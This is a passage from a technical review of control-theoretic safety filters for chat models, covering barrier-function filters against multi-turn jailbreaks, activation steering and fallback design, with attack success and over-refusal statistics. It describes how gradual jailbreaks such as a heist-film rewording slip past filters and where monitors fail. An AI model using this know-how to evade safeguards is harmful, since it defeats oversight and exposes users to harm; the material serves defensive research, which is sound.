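Gradual attacks violate this assumption because their early messages are meant to look harmless. The training data provide evidence of this. Hu and colleagues excluded Acronym, one of their four attack methods, from the tests because it succeeded too often in a single turn. If some opening messages succeed immediately, the mild opening of a gradual attack can't be the most dangerous one available.

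The corollary also has a logical gap, as a small invented example shows. A user can open with message A or B and follow it with C or D. The table gives the danger scores.

| Opening message | Score of the opening | Score of C afterwards | Score of D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.9 |

Suppose the recorded attack is A followed by C. A is the more dangerous opening, C is the more dangerous message after A, and A is the opening that makes C most dangerous. Every assumption of the corollary holds and both scores are negative, so by the corollary, the conversation is safe. But B followed by D scores +0.9. B looks milder than A and becomes dangerous only when D follows it, as in a gradual jailbreak. The corollary compares the recorded pair only with pairs that differ from it in one message. To be valid, it would need the assumption that the recorded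 pair is the worst of all pairs.

The look-ahead condition is used only during training. A penalty applies whenever the next message in a recorded attack has a positive danger score, except in the last three turns. Hu and colleagues exempt these turns because they assume safety can no longer be assured by then. They acknowledge that the true number is unknown, and the results depend heavily on how many turns they exempt. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and no margin, the ActorAttack suite succeeded 44.5% of the time when they exempted two turns, 13.5% with three and 19.5% with four.

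Leaving out the penalty raised ActorAttack's success rate from 13.5% to 38.5%, and the rates of two other suites by 5 and 12.5 percentage points. The reason isn't obvious, because the penalty lowers the scores of early messages, which by itself would make the filter more lenient. The penalty changes how the filter rates a conversation but doesn't affect what the chat model would say.

### What the filter does in a conversation

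The filter that Hu and colleagues deploy blocks a message if

h(x(k−1), u(k)) + η ≥ 0.

The filter doesn't search for worse messages or predict the next turn. The paper compares it with a Q-filter, a tool from robotics that scores a state and a proposed action together. A Q-filter's score for the car would account for what happens later, so coasting for one more second from 45 metres would score badly even though the car hits nothing during that second. The label behind h, by contrast, covers only the next reply.

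This is not a weakness in principle if the filter can always fall back on a harmless refusal, because it then doesn't need the theorem. Its safety depends entirely on the accuracy of h.

In one published example, an attacker seeks instructions for a bank robbery through questions about heist films. The first five messages score −0.56, −0.62, −0.0010, −0.0011 and −0.22, and the judge rates the replies between 1 and 3. The sixth message, which asks for an outline of a heist, scores +0.0002 and the filter blocks it. Without the filter, the model writes the outline, which the judge rates 5.

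The scores do not rise steadily before the failure. The fifth message scores as much safer than the two before it, so a monitor that looked for a rising trend would have lowered its risk estimate just before the harmful request. The filter had a lead of 0 turns, so it didn't forecast the harm.

After the block, the attacker asked for an example scene from a film. This version scored −0.0009 and got through, and the judge rated the reply 3. The blocked message had not changed the state, so the filter treated the new wording as if the first had never been sent. *TRACE*, by contrast, counts repeated rewording after refusals as evidence of an attack. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader objection to filters that detect and block. Even if the filter stops the final answer, an attacker can still use informative replies received between blocks to improve the next message.

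In this example, the scores of the blocked request and the one that passed differ by only 0.0011 on a scale from −1 to 1. No message in the conversations that Hu and colleagues print scores above 0.0016, including those that drew replies rated 5. The training penalty is a likely cause, because it pushes positive scores down and stops when they reach zero. Whatever the cause, many messages score so close to the threshold that a tiny margin can change whether the filter blocks them. With a margin of 0.001, it would have blocked the request for a film scene too.

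### What the margin buys and costs

Hu and colleagues ran three attack suites on 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public test collection. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on two models from 2024.

| Model and attack suite | No filter | Margin 0 | Margin 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ActorAttack | 60.0% | 21.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, Crescendo | 56.5% | 48.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o, Opposite-day | 72.5% | 64.5% | 32.5% |
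| Llama-3-8B, ActorAttack | 42.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, Crescendo | 45.0% | 36.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, Opposite-day | 40.5% | 31.0% | 15.0% |

Without a margin, the filter stops most ActorAttack attacks but relatively few from the other two suites. Adding the margin produces the larger reductions. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. On GPT-5, attack success rates fell from 32.5–35.5% to 4.0–15.0%. The reduction was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5 against Crescendo, from 37.0% to 30.0%.

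Each attack was limited to eight turns. A refusal by the model did not use up a turn, but a block by the filter apparently did. Some of the reduction may therefore come from attackers running out of turns, and an attacker allowed more turns might do better.

The drop in performance caused by the margin is clearest on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in general knowledge. Llama-3-8B scored 66.0 without the filter, 64.5 with a margin of 0 and 46.7 with a margin of 0.001. Hu and colleagues count a blocked question as a wrong answer, so the scores can be used to estimate roughly how many questions the filter blocked. If it blocks questions regardless of whether the model would have answered correctly, the fall from 66.0 to 46.7 means that it blocked about 29% of them. The same calculation gives between 28% and 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 and Phi-4, as one would expect from a filter whose decisions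 depend on the question and not on the model.

At a margin of 0, the filter blocked only about 2% of the exam questions. More than a quarter of these ordinary questions therefore have danger scores between −0.001 and 0, close to those of the heist requests. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to the questions covering general knowledge outside the filter's training data and coming without any earlier conversation. Training the filter only on attacks would produce this problem.

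The filter does much better on tests of over-refusal, which use harmless requests that sound dangerous. On one of them, XSTest, the refusal rate for Llama-3-8B rose only from 7.8% to 9.6% at the larger margin. A developer who looked only at XSTest would conclude that the filter hardly affects innocent users.

Hu and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.0005 as a compromise. At that setting, ActorAttack succeeded 5.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 3.0% on Phi-4. They didn't publish MMLU scores for this margin, but the scores at 0.0004 and 0.0006 imply that the barrier function blocks between 9% and 15% of the exam questions.

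A version of the filter trained without ActorAttack and Opposite-day still reduced the success of those attacks on Llama-3-8B to 17.5% and 15.0%, so the predictor learned something that carries over between methods. In another test, an adaptive attacker generated three candidate messages at each turn and sent the one with the highest danger score. Success on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the filter at margin 0 rose from 43.0% to 43.5%. This is weak evidence about evasion, because high scores lead to a block and an attacker trying to get past the filter would prefer low ones.

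It is also unclear how much the filter gains from treating the dialogue as a system with a state. When Hu and colleagues tested it on human-written attacks condensed into a single message, it reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 76.7% to 20.1%. A single message has no history to track, so the filter was acting as an ordinary text classifier. Their ablations cover the training penalties and the choice of embedding model, but none removes the state. Removing it would show whether the learned dynamics add anything to a classifier that reads each message by itself.

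### An independent test

*TRACE* compared defences, running the released networks with a margin of 0 in front of Llama-3.1-8B. The average success rate fell from 74.9% to 50.6%, but individual results varied widely.

| Attack suite | No filter | With the filter | In the filter's training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% | No |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% | Yes |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% | No |
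| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% | Yes |
| FITD | 80.8% | 74.2% | No |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% | No |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% | No |

The researchers attribute the pattern to the barrier generalising to some styles of attack and not to others. That explains the weak results on X-Teaming, Chain-of-Attacks and FITD. It doesn't explain why the filter stops nearly all ICON attacks, which it was not trained on, while most Crescendo attacks succeed even though the training data included 1,000 Crescendo conversations. ICON hides its request in long forged documents, which may have unusual embeddings.

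The example command in Hu's *NBF-LLM*, the page that accompanies the published code, uses a margin of 0.001. A larger margin would probably have stopped more attacks in the independent test but also blocked more harmless questions. The attackers also had several attempts at each goal, for example three Crescendo conversations of up to ten rounds each.

On the two suites that both papers used, the independent results agree closely with the original ones at the same margin. Hu and colleagues found that the filter removed 20% of successful Crescendo attacks on Llama-3-8B, and *TRACE* reports 19% on Llama-3.1-8B. For ActorAttack, the figures are 72% and 83%. The original paper's stronger results come mostly from the larger margin, and the newer paper's weakest results come from attacks that the original didn't include.

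### Why a negative score is not a guarantee

With the filter running, every message that reaches the model has a danger score below −η. The proof assumes that a negative score guarantees a safe reply. If that were true, no attack could succeed, so each successful attack is a counterexample to this assumption. The assumption could fail for several reasons, and the published results help distinguish them.

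The filter works only slightly better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose replies the networks learned from, than on other models. At margin 0, it removed 77% of successful ActorAttack attempts on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 65% on GPT-4o and 72% on Llama-3-8B. For Crescendo, it removed 23%, 14% and 20%. The learned dynamics might be wrong for the other two models, which could explain the difference, but most of the failures also occur on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

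The judge's labels are open to dispute. A reply rated 4 counts as safe, while the outline for a "Diamond Vault Heist", which reads partly like a film plot, counts as a complete failure. But Hu and colleagues used the same judge, GPT-4o, to label the training data and to decide whether an attack had succeeded. If the judge is consistently too lenient or too strict, the filter learns the same standard that the test later applies. Bad labels therefore can't easily explain why so many attacks succeed by the judge's own standard, though they can make the success rates meaningless as measures of real harm.

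The results on X-Teaming and Chain-of-Attacks clearly show that recorded attacks are not the worst case, but this can't fully explain why attacks still succeed with the filter on. The filter was trained on Crescendo attacks against GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored by the same judge, and only the harmful goals in the test were new. Crescendo still succeeded 43.0% of the time at margin 0, compared with 56.0% without the filter.

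The remaining explanation is that the predictor is inaccurate, and the published training curves support this. They show the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gives to the correct score. Spreading the probability evenly over the five scores gives a loss of ln 5, or 1.61. The loss stays at about 1.0 or higher, which corresponds to a typical probability of at most about 37% for the correct score. Some of this uncertainty is harmless, because confusing a 1 with a 2 doesn't affect safety, but the predictor is far from the certainty that the proof needs.

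Better networks would reduce the error but not eliminate it. Hu and colleagues ran the chat models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes replies partly random, so no function of the user's messages can predict which reply will come. The embeddings also miss some small wording changes that matter.

### A small filter for any model

Even without the theorem, the method is a useful classifier of user messages. It has about 115 million parameters, including the embedding model, compared with 8 billion for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. Because the filter uses only the user's messages, a company can put it in front of a model without access to that model's weights or activations, but the filter can't take the model's replies into account.

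In the independent test, the neural barrier function stopped more attacks than Llama Guard 3, a much larger classifier adapted to read whole conversations. Attacks succeeded 50.6% of the time on average with the barrier function and 55.1% with Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 left slightly more harmless requests fully answered, 90.3% against 87.5%. When a reminder to be careful was added to the model's instructions, attacks succeeded 44.0% of the time, but the model fully answered only 61.1% of the harmless requests. X-Guard, a version of the chat model retrained on multi-turn attacks, matched the barrier function's 87.5% on harmless requests and reduced attack success to 44.4%, though a company that rents access to someone else's model usually can't retrain it this way.

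An operator can change the margin without retraining. A children's service might accept a large margin that blocks many questions, but a study aid that blocked 29% of exam questions would be of little use. Adding ordinary conversations to the training data might ease this conflict between safety and usefulness, because the filter would then have examples of the questions it now blocks by mistake.

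Hu and colleagues also suggest choosing the margin by conformal calibration, as *Conf-Guard* does with its threshold.

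## Filters that change the model's reply

A filter on the model's side can reword a reply as well as block it. Some filters work while the model is writing, so each token is a time step and the dynamics are the model's computation. Others check a whole reply or action at a time, and their dynamics include what the user and the world do next.

### Removing tokens

The forerunner was CBF-LLM, which Miyaoka and Inoue published in 2024. Its score h is positive for acceptable text and negative for unacceptable text. If x is the text so far and xt is the same text with the candidate token t added, the filter allows t only if

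h(xt) ≥ γ h(x),

where γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that γ is 0.5 and the text scores 0.8. A token that brings the score down to 0.4 may appear, but one that brings it down to 0.3 may not, even though the text would still be acceptable. This is the car's barrier condition in discrete steps. The filter sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the rest. As Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, no other change that obeys the rule has a smaller KL divergence from the model's original probabilities.

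The classifier behind h was trained on complete texts but is applied to fragments. In Miyaoka and Inoue's example, a filter that checks every token might stop "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" at "clumsy". They instead draft several tokens and check the score at the end of the draft. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) addresses the same problem by letting the designer cap the rate of unnecessary interventions.

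A barrier function also requires that some permitted input exists in every state. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that, in a continuous-time model of a language model, controlling only the first token is enough to make any function that meets mild assumptions a barrier function. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a similar result for toxicity classifiers, which holds for almost every choice of the model's weights. So a correction nearly always exists in these idealised models. But if almost any classifier can be a barrier function, being one is no evidence that a classifier recognises toxic text. Singh and colleagues calculate how large a disturbance their safety margin can tolerate, but a margin doesn't help with text that the classifier misjudges completely.

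### Predicting where a reply is heading

CBF-LLM scores the text so far, whereas BRT-Align estimates how the reply will end. Karnik and Bansal (2025) introduce BRT-Align in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*. BRT stands for backward reachable tube, another term for the unsafe region when failure has to occur within a given time.

The state z in BRT-Align is the model's activations at the latest token, taken from one middle layer. The model always picks the likeliest next token, so the beginning of a reply determines the rest. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive, and the safety margin ℓ is 0.5 minus that probability. The value of a state is the lowest margin from that point to the end of the reply:

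V(z(t)) = min ℓ(z(τ)), with the minimum over all τ from t to the end.

If the probability of offence is 0.1 at one token, 0.2 at the next and 0.9 at the last, the margins are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.4. V is therefore −0.4 from the start, while the text is still harmless. A neural network learns to estimate V from the activations, so the filter can use it before the reply is complete.

The steering rule leaves the activations z unchanged while V(z) is above a threshold. Otherwise, it samples small changes ε at random and adds the one with the highest V(z + ε).

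In practice, Karnik and Bansal train the network on what the model does when nobody intervenes, so the states in their tube are more like the car 60 metres from the wall with a drowsy driver than the car at 39 metres. Steering can therefore work, whereas it could not help in states that were truly beyond rescue.

Karnik and Bansal tested five open models on three collections of prompts. On Llama 2 7B, the monitor recognised 98% of the replies that would become offensive, but also flagged 25% of the harmless ones. On one collection, 14% of that model's replies were offensive, and at that rate about 39% of the alarms would be correct. They reported an average warning of 7 to 10 tokens, or about five to eight words.

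Steering made 54% to 85% of otherwise offensive replies inoffensive, depending on the model. The same classifier supplied the training signal and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from replies it misclassifies as inoffensive. The test covered only offensive language, so politely worded instructions for a crime would pass.

Steering made replies less coherent, which Karnik and Bansal measured as the similarity between the embeddings of prompt and reply. On Qwen2-1.5B, coherence was 0.47, compared with 0.56 for SaP, a rival method that made far fewer replies safe. In one case, Llama 2 continued a prompt with a question about sexual violence, and steering changed it to a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm. In a chat, a sentence like this would also enter the transcript and influence later replies.

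### Barriers inside the model

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also edits activations, but calculates the correction with a formula instead of searching for it. Small neural networks learn a score b that is positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. The training labels apply to whole replies, so every token of a harmful reply counts as unsafe, including the harmless words at its start. The networks may therefore learn to anticipate harm.

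Let h(t−1) and h(t) be the activations at the previous and current tokens, so the latest movement is h(t) − h(t−1). If b is negative at h(t), the filter replaces this movement with the closest one, u, that satisfies

∇b · u ≥ −α b(h(t)),

and sets the current activations to h(t−1) + u. The gradient ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest, and α is the strength of the correction. Suppose that b fell from 1 to −2 in one step and that b is linear. The new movement must raise b by at least 2α. If α is 0.01, this cancels the fall and leaves b at 1.02, whereas an α of 1 leaves it at 3. Any part of the movement that doesn't affect b stays the same. Activation capping always pushes along one fixed axis, but here the direction depends on the current activations.

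The formula accounts only for the filter's effect on the activations, not for how the language model will compute the next token, so the filter has to check again at every step. Tran and colleagues say they offer no worst-case guarantee, partly because activations that look safe can still produce harmful text after passing through later layers.

They tested the filter on 80 harmful goals kept out of training, but with the same nine attack methods that had generated the training data. They also tested it with an adaptive attack, not used in training, that searches for wording that defeats the filtered model. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the filter, then with it.

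| Model | Success of nine familiar attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Over-refusal | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5%, 0.0% | 70%, 53% | 28.0%, 32.0% | 74.2, 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2%, 0.8% | 74%, 20% | 20.4%, 21.0% | 64.2, 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1%, 1.3% | 72%, 2% | 41.6%, 43.4% | 20.9, 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9%, 0.7% | 62%, 25% | 27.6%, 29.4% | 24.9, 13.0 |

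The filter stops nearly all the familiar attacks on all four models, but it protects unevenly against the adaptive attack. On Gemma, the adaptive attack succeeded 53% to 73% of the time across the seven filter strengths tested, compared with 70% without the filter. The table shows the most favourable of these settings, so it is doubtful that the filter protects Gemma against this attack at all.

Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost half. Three other ways of editing the same layer gave nearly the same score, between 12.4 and 13.1, so the cause is probably something the methods share rather than the barrier itself. But a stronger correction, with α at 1, made Qwen refuse 77% of harmless requests and lowered its MMLU exam score from 55.7 to 37.8.

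Tran and colleagues also compared curved and flat boundaries on Qwen. They trained 14 barriers, one for each category of harm, both as neural networks, which can learn curved boundaries, and as linear probes, which can learn only flat ones. Without a filter, 22.8% of replies were harmful. Merging all 14 barriers into one score reduced this to 0.86% with the neural networks and 2.89% with the linear probes. Enforcing the 14 conditions separately reduced it to 1.82% and 8.87%, respectively. Curved boundaries therefore seem to describe harmful activations better.

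The figure of 0.86% owes something to how the barriers were merged. The merged score is

B = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κ b(k)),

where the sum covers all the barriers b(k). For large κ, B is close to the lowest individual score, as it should be if every condition has to hold. But Tran and colleagues set κ to 0.01, and with 14 barriers that puts B about 264 (100 × ln 14) below the average score. Unless the individual scores run into the hundreds, B is negative everywhere, the merged safe set is empty, and every correction is very large. At a κ of 50, the harmful rate was 7.6%, higher than the 4.7% that a single barrier achieved on average. The experiment also used an α of 1, the strength that did so much damage in the earlier test, and measured only harmful replies.

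The method's corrections took 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 for SaP, and complete replies took about 12% longer than without a filter.

### Why safe replies do not add up to a safe conversation

A reply, unlike a car's movements, can be undone until the user sees it. *RBCBF*, another method from 2026, uses this by going back to an earlier point in the text and continuing from there. A service that holds back each reply until it is complete can also check it and discard it. Within a single reply, then, predicting a few tokens ahead saves computation and lets the service display text as the model writes it, but it prevents no more harm than an equally accurate check of the finished reply would.

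The barrier condition limits how far the activations can move towards the unsafe region while the model generates text, but not how far the next user message can move them. To cover a whole conversation, a designer would have to show that no plausible user message could move the activations out of the safe set. Hu and colleagues attempted this from the user's side.

Harm can also be spread over several replies. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) describes a model that answered a single question about an image safely, but moved from neutral advice to an unsafe procedure when the same request was split over four turns. BRT-Align and BarrierSteer would also most likely leave "take a bowl" unchanged, because it doesn't resemble any harmful reply in their training data.

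Small failure rates also add up over repeated attempts. At BarrierSteer's average failure rate of 0.66% for Qwen, an attacker making 100 independent, equally difficult attempts would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) presents a method for agents that compresses the interaction history into a numerical summary and feeds it into the model before the model produces its next action. This gives the filter a conversation-level state, but the designer still has to define failure.

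### Defining failure by outcomes

Safe text doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tests the same hazardous tasks in conversation and in simulated robot control. In one task, a model refused to light a candle in every chat test and lit it in every simulator test.

ReGuard, the filter by Pandya and colleagues, learns from what happens in the world. A margin ℓ(s) measures how far the world's state s is from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The safety value of a situation is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the AI does its best to avoid failure:

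V(z) = max over strategies of (min over time of ℓ(s)),

where z is the AI's internal representation of the interaction so far. If V is negative, even the best strategy ends in failure.

Nobody can try every strategy, so Pandya and colleagues use a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a situation to the values of the situations that can follow it:

Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(s′), E[V(z′)]} and V(z) = max Q(z, a) over all actions a.

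Here s′ and z′ are the state and its representation after action a, and E is an average over possible outcomes. An action is only as good as the worse of two margins, the one immediately after it and the best one achievable from then on. Suppose driving straight on keeps a car 4 metres from the nearest obstacle now but makes it certain to overlap another by half a metre later. Driving straight on then has a Q of −0.5. If steering left takes the car within 1 metre of an obstacle now and leaves 3 metres afterwards, its Q is 1.

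The filter uses Q both to monitor actions and to choose a fallback. It lets an action through if Q is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. Pandya and colleagues train with a slightly discounted version of the equation because standard learning methods are not guaranteed to converge with the original. BRT-Align uses the same discounted form, but without a choice of actions.

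The average in the equation makes ReGuard less cautious than Bajcsy and Fisac's theory. If a reply leads to a value of 10 with half of users and −5 with the other half, the average is 2.5 and the filter allows the reply. This doesn't matter in the driving simulation, because the car always responds the same way.

### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the simulated driving test, a model reads a description of the car's position and chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight for the next 5 metres. ReGuard is a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained by trial and error in this simulator. When it did all the driving, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. A controller trained with direct access to the simulator's state succeeded in 85.2% of runs. GPT-5, with minimal thinking and no training for the task, succeeded in 39.5%.

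The same small model succeeded in 81.9% of runs when its training signal came from the controller with full access, but in only 44.4% when the signal came from another language model judging whether each action looked safe. This difference matters for dialogue because designers usually have a judge's opinion and no record of the outcome.

ReGuard also overestimated its ability to recover. It classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its fallback would fail. The general guarantee for safety filters assumes that the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will work, and this assumption failed even in the simulator where ReGuard was trained.

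ReGuard, used as a filter for other Llama models, raised their success rates more than any alternative that Pandya and colleagues tested. A filter that could only stop the car had the fewest crashes, because each stop ended the simulation, but it did not increase the number of cars that reached the goal. This filter used the short-sighted monitor described earlier, and adding a skilled recovery driver hardly helped.

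A shopping task can also reach a point of no return. Suppose a cart holds items costing $20, $15, $12, $10, $8, $7 and $6, the budget is $50, and the assistant can remove only two items before checkout. If it removes the $6 item first, the total falls from $78 to $72, and even removing the $20 item next leaves $52. In a task of this kind, ReGuard finished within budget from seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o, with no special training, also did so from seven, and three small Llama models did so from four or five. With only eight carts, these differences are weak evidence.

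In the test closest to a conversation, the AI advised a driver, played by another language model, in full sentences. Without ReGuard, 44.9% of runs succeeded. With ReGuard stepping in when the driver's intended action looked dangerous, 64.2% succeeded, although it intervened at 62% of steps.

However, the controller with full access had given the adviser the correct action, so the test measured only whether the adviser could get the driver to comply. In a version with advice at every step, an untrained model that was also given the correct action achieved 82.4%, close to ReGuard's 84.9%. A second simulated driver had instructions to do the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent. ReGuard raised this driver's success rate from 26.4% to 41.6%, partly by stressing the danger and writing the recommended action in capitals. A reward based only on outcomes does not penalize a filter for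 alarming people unnecessarily if alarm works, so a conversational version would also need limits on how it persuades.

### What the filter should do instead

The right fallback in a conversation depends on the kind of harm, whereas for a car it is nearly always full braking. Refusing works when someone seeks forbidden instructions, because giving the answer is the harm. But if the child in the popcorn conversation writes that the microwave is smoking, refusing to discuss it would be the most dangerous reply.

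Redirecting the conversation gives the user something useful. In the example from *SaFeR-Steer*, the trained model kept refusing to give the harmful details but offered defensive alternatives. This fits the earlier finding by Uppaal and colleagues that turning a request into a safer task produced far fewer unsafe answers than replying in general terms. Reminding the model of its instructions suits drift, where the model's behaviour is the problem, but the reminder may need repeating if the user keeps pressing.

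Handing the conversation to a person takes time. If a trained listener needs ten minutes to join and the user writes once a minute, the monitor must raise the alarm ten turns before the harm. *SafeDream*, the forecasting monitor described earlier, warned about one turn ahead on average. Ending the chat is immediate, but it leaves someone in distress alone.

*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) compares ways of using a fallback over a long relationship. Simulated users move through five stages, from treating a chatbot as a tool to letting it displace human relationships, which counts as the harm. At each turn, the system picks one of five kinds of reply, ranging from reinforcing companionship (assigned a usefulness of 1) to the fallback of redirecting the user towards other people (0.25). The planner allows a reply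 only if some sequence of later replies would keep the estimated risk below a limit under each of three models of the user. The table shows results over 30 turns, with the planner choosing replies two turns ahead and a risk limit of 5%.

| Method | Users harmed | Turns spent on the fallback | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly agreeable chatbot | 67.7% | 10.3% | 0.76 |
| Crisis detector | 4.3% | 44.0% | 0.67 |
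| Filter that reads only the latest message | 2.7% | 27.7% | 0.67 |
| Filter with memory | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.68 |
| Planner | 2.7% | 18.4% | 0.67 |

The planner did not reduce the number of users harmed compared with the filter that read only the latest message, but it used the fallback a third less often. Planning seven turns ahead lowered harm to 0.2% and usefulness to 0.62. With a weaker fallback and two-turn planning, the planner still kept harm at 2.7%, but usefulness fell from 0.67 to 0.63. The car with only engine braking has the same trade-off. Picano and Niyato likewise find that looking ahead matters most when protective replies have little effect.

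There is little evidence about fallbacks in real services, and most of it describes their design. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports on a large-scale assistant that runs checks before, during and after generation. If the component that plans its actions exceeds its step limit or receives inconsistent information, the assistant gives a conservative answer based on the information it already has. The fallback cannot invent actions or bypass the safety rules, and the system logs what triggered it. The logs separate technical faults, such as a timeout, from cases where no permitted action existed, because different teams have to fix the two kinds of problem.

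*SayDo* also ran into providers' own filters. In its single-turn tests, one such filter blocked Claude Fable 5.2's first answer 32 times, mostly in a task whose plan involved mixing chemicals that give off a toxic gas. Blocking is a reasonable fallback for a plan nobody has started. Neither work measures whether the fallback kept people safer than a different one would have.

### Training on simulated users

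ReGuard needs a simulator that predicts outcomes reliably, which Pandya and colleagues list as a limitation. A driving simulator can calculate outcomes from the laws of motion. A conversation simulator would have to predict how people react to replies they have never received, including whether they believe them, act on them or leave.

Picano and Niyato based some of their simulator on data. Escalation is 7.4 times as likely after a reinforcing reply as after a neutral one, a ratio reported for conversations with frequent sycophancy. After a neutral reply, a user has a 1/8 chance per turn of returning to the previous stage. But they found no published figure for how often a neutral reply leads to escalation, so they assumed 6% per turn before adjusting for the type of user. They also chose the values for the strength of the fallback and the usefulness of each reply. The three user models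 in the safety check differ from the standard one by at most 25%, so the check protects against small errors in these numbers but not against a wrong model of how people become dependent. The simulated users also stay for all 30 turns, whereas a real person who tires of being redirected can switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

Language models that play users produce more natural text, but they may still react differently from people. Jin and colleagues found that leading models were poor at inferring what users were thinking. A filter trained against a simulated user can also learn to exploit that user's quirks. For example, an adviser might write in capitals because one particular model follows instructions written that way.

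Simulation is more convincing for attacks than for lonely or deluded users. Real attackers can use the same automated tools as researchers, so an automated attacker is an example of the threat, even if it doesn't cover every method. A simulated user is only a hypothesis about how a lonely or deluded person behaves. Simulating these users can still expose a filter that fails even under favourable assumptions, and it can show which assumptions most affect the choice of fallback, as the test with a weaker fallback did.

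A simulator is good enough to train on only if it predicts the effect of an intervention well, and a provider cannot check this from ordinary chat logs alone. Where two fallbacks are both acceptable, such as two ways of suggesting that a user talk to a friend, the provider could assign them at random and compare what users do next with the simulator's predictions.

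## What can be guaranteed about a conversation

A safety certificate for a physical machine is conditional. For example, if the brakes always slow the car at 5 metres per second squared and the monitor measures distance and speed correctly, the car will not hit the wall. Bajcsy and Fisac explain that engineers value this form because a catastrophe is impossible while the assumptions hold, so a failure can only mean that an assumption was wrong. They expect AI systems to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, because it is extremely hard to say where a learned model's errors begin and end.

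### What a certificate needs

To certify a system, an engineer needs a model of the dynamics with a bounded error, a limit on the disturbances, and a fallback that works.

A safety guarantee doesn't require an exact model of the dynamics. An engineer who is unsure of the car's braking power can plan for the worst case, such as a wet road, and have the filter brake earlier. For dialogue, researchers can measure prediction errors on recorded conversations, but nobody has a bound on those errors that also holds for new conversations. A small error in a predicted embedding could also mean a large error in safety, for example if the word "microwave-safe" is missing.

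Disturbances in engineering have physical limits. Analyses of how aircraft avoid collisions, for example, assume limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. A user talking to an assistant, however, can type anything and then do anything. Bajcsy and Fisac let the designer choose which human actions to allow for, from every possible action to only reasonable ones. If the designer allows every action, there may be no safe states, because a child might put a metal spoon in the microwave whatever the assistant writes. The designer can instead exclude people who knowingly harm themselves, but then the guarantee doesn't cover them. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using a language model to generate plausible user replies, but a sample of replies can miss the one that causes harm.

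The fallback is the easiest requirement to meet when the harm is forbidden text, because a separate checker can always send a fixed refusal. It is much harder to meet when the user is in crisis or already holds a false belief.

Even if all three requirements are met, Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem for safety filters guarantees only that the system stays out of the inferred failure set. That set depends on what the AI recognises as harm, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the user's safety. For example, if the AI never considers that the bowl might be metal, the microwave can catch fire even though the theorem holds.

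A guarantee also has little value if the system meets it by being useless. A chatbot that answers every message with the same harmless sentence will never produce forbidden text. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that if avoiding failure were enough, we could leave the system off.

### Reachability and controllability

The reachable set contains every outcome that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given starting state. A system is controllable if every outcome of interest is reachable from every starting state. A car without a reverse gear on a one-way road can reach only places ahead of it, so it is not controllable. For safety, the ideal result would be a proof that failure lies outside the reachable set, because then no user could cause it.

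In 2023 Soatto and colleagues asked what a language model can be made to say. They note that a well-trained model can produce any meaningful sentence with a probability above zero, but that probability may be far too small to matter. They therefore call a model controllable only if, for every meaning, some prompt makes the model express it almost surely within a limited number of steps.

Soatto and colleagues conclude that well-trained chatbots are controllable in this sense, but their argument depends on the postulate that the model maps meanings to meanings almost one-to-one. Someone could then work backwards from any desired output to a prompt that produces it. They call this postulate the most fragile part of their analysis and write that testing it would require experiments that aren't yet feasible.

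Soatto and colleagues also describe safety as a contest over time. An attacker tries to bring the chatbot to a toxic state in as few turns as possible. The designer adds inputs, such as a reminder to be nice, to make the attack take as many turns as possible while changing harmless replies as little as possible. These inputs delay failure but do not rule it out, and the researchers do not expect anyone to be able to compute the best strategy for a real chatbot.

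Later that year, Bhargava and colleagues measured how far short prompts can steer a model. For each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, they searched for a few tokens to put in front that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. With at most 10 added tokens, they could obtain the passage's true next token more than 97% of the time on all three Falcon and Llama models they tested. When the target was one of the 75 tokens that were already most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn from the whole range, from most to least likely, they succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7B. Four added tokens were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

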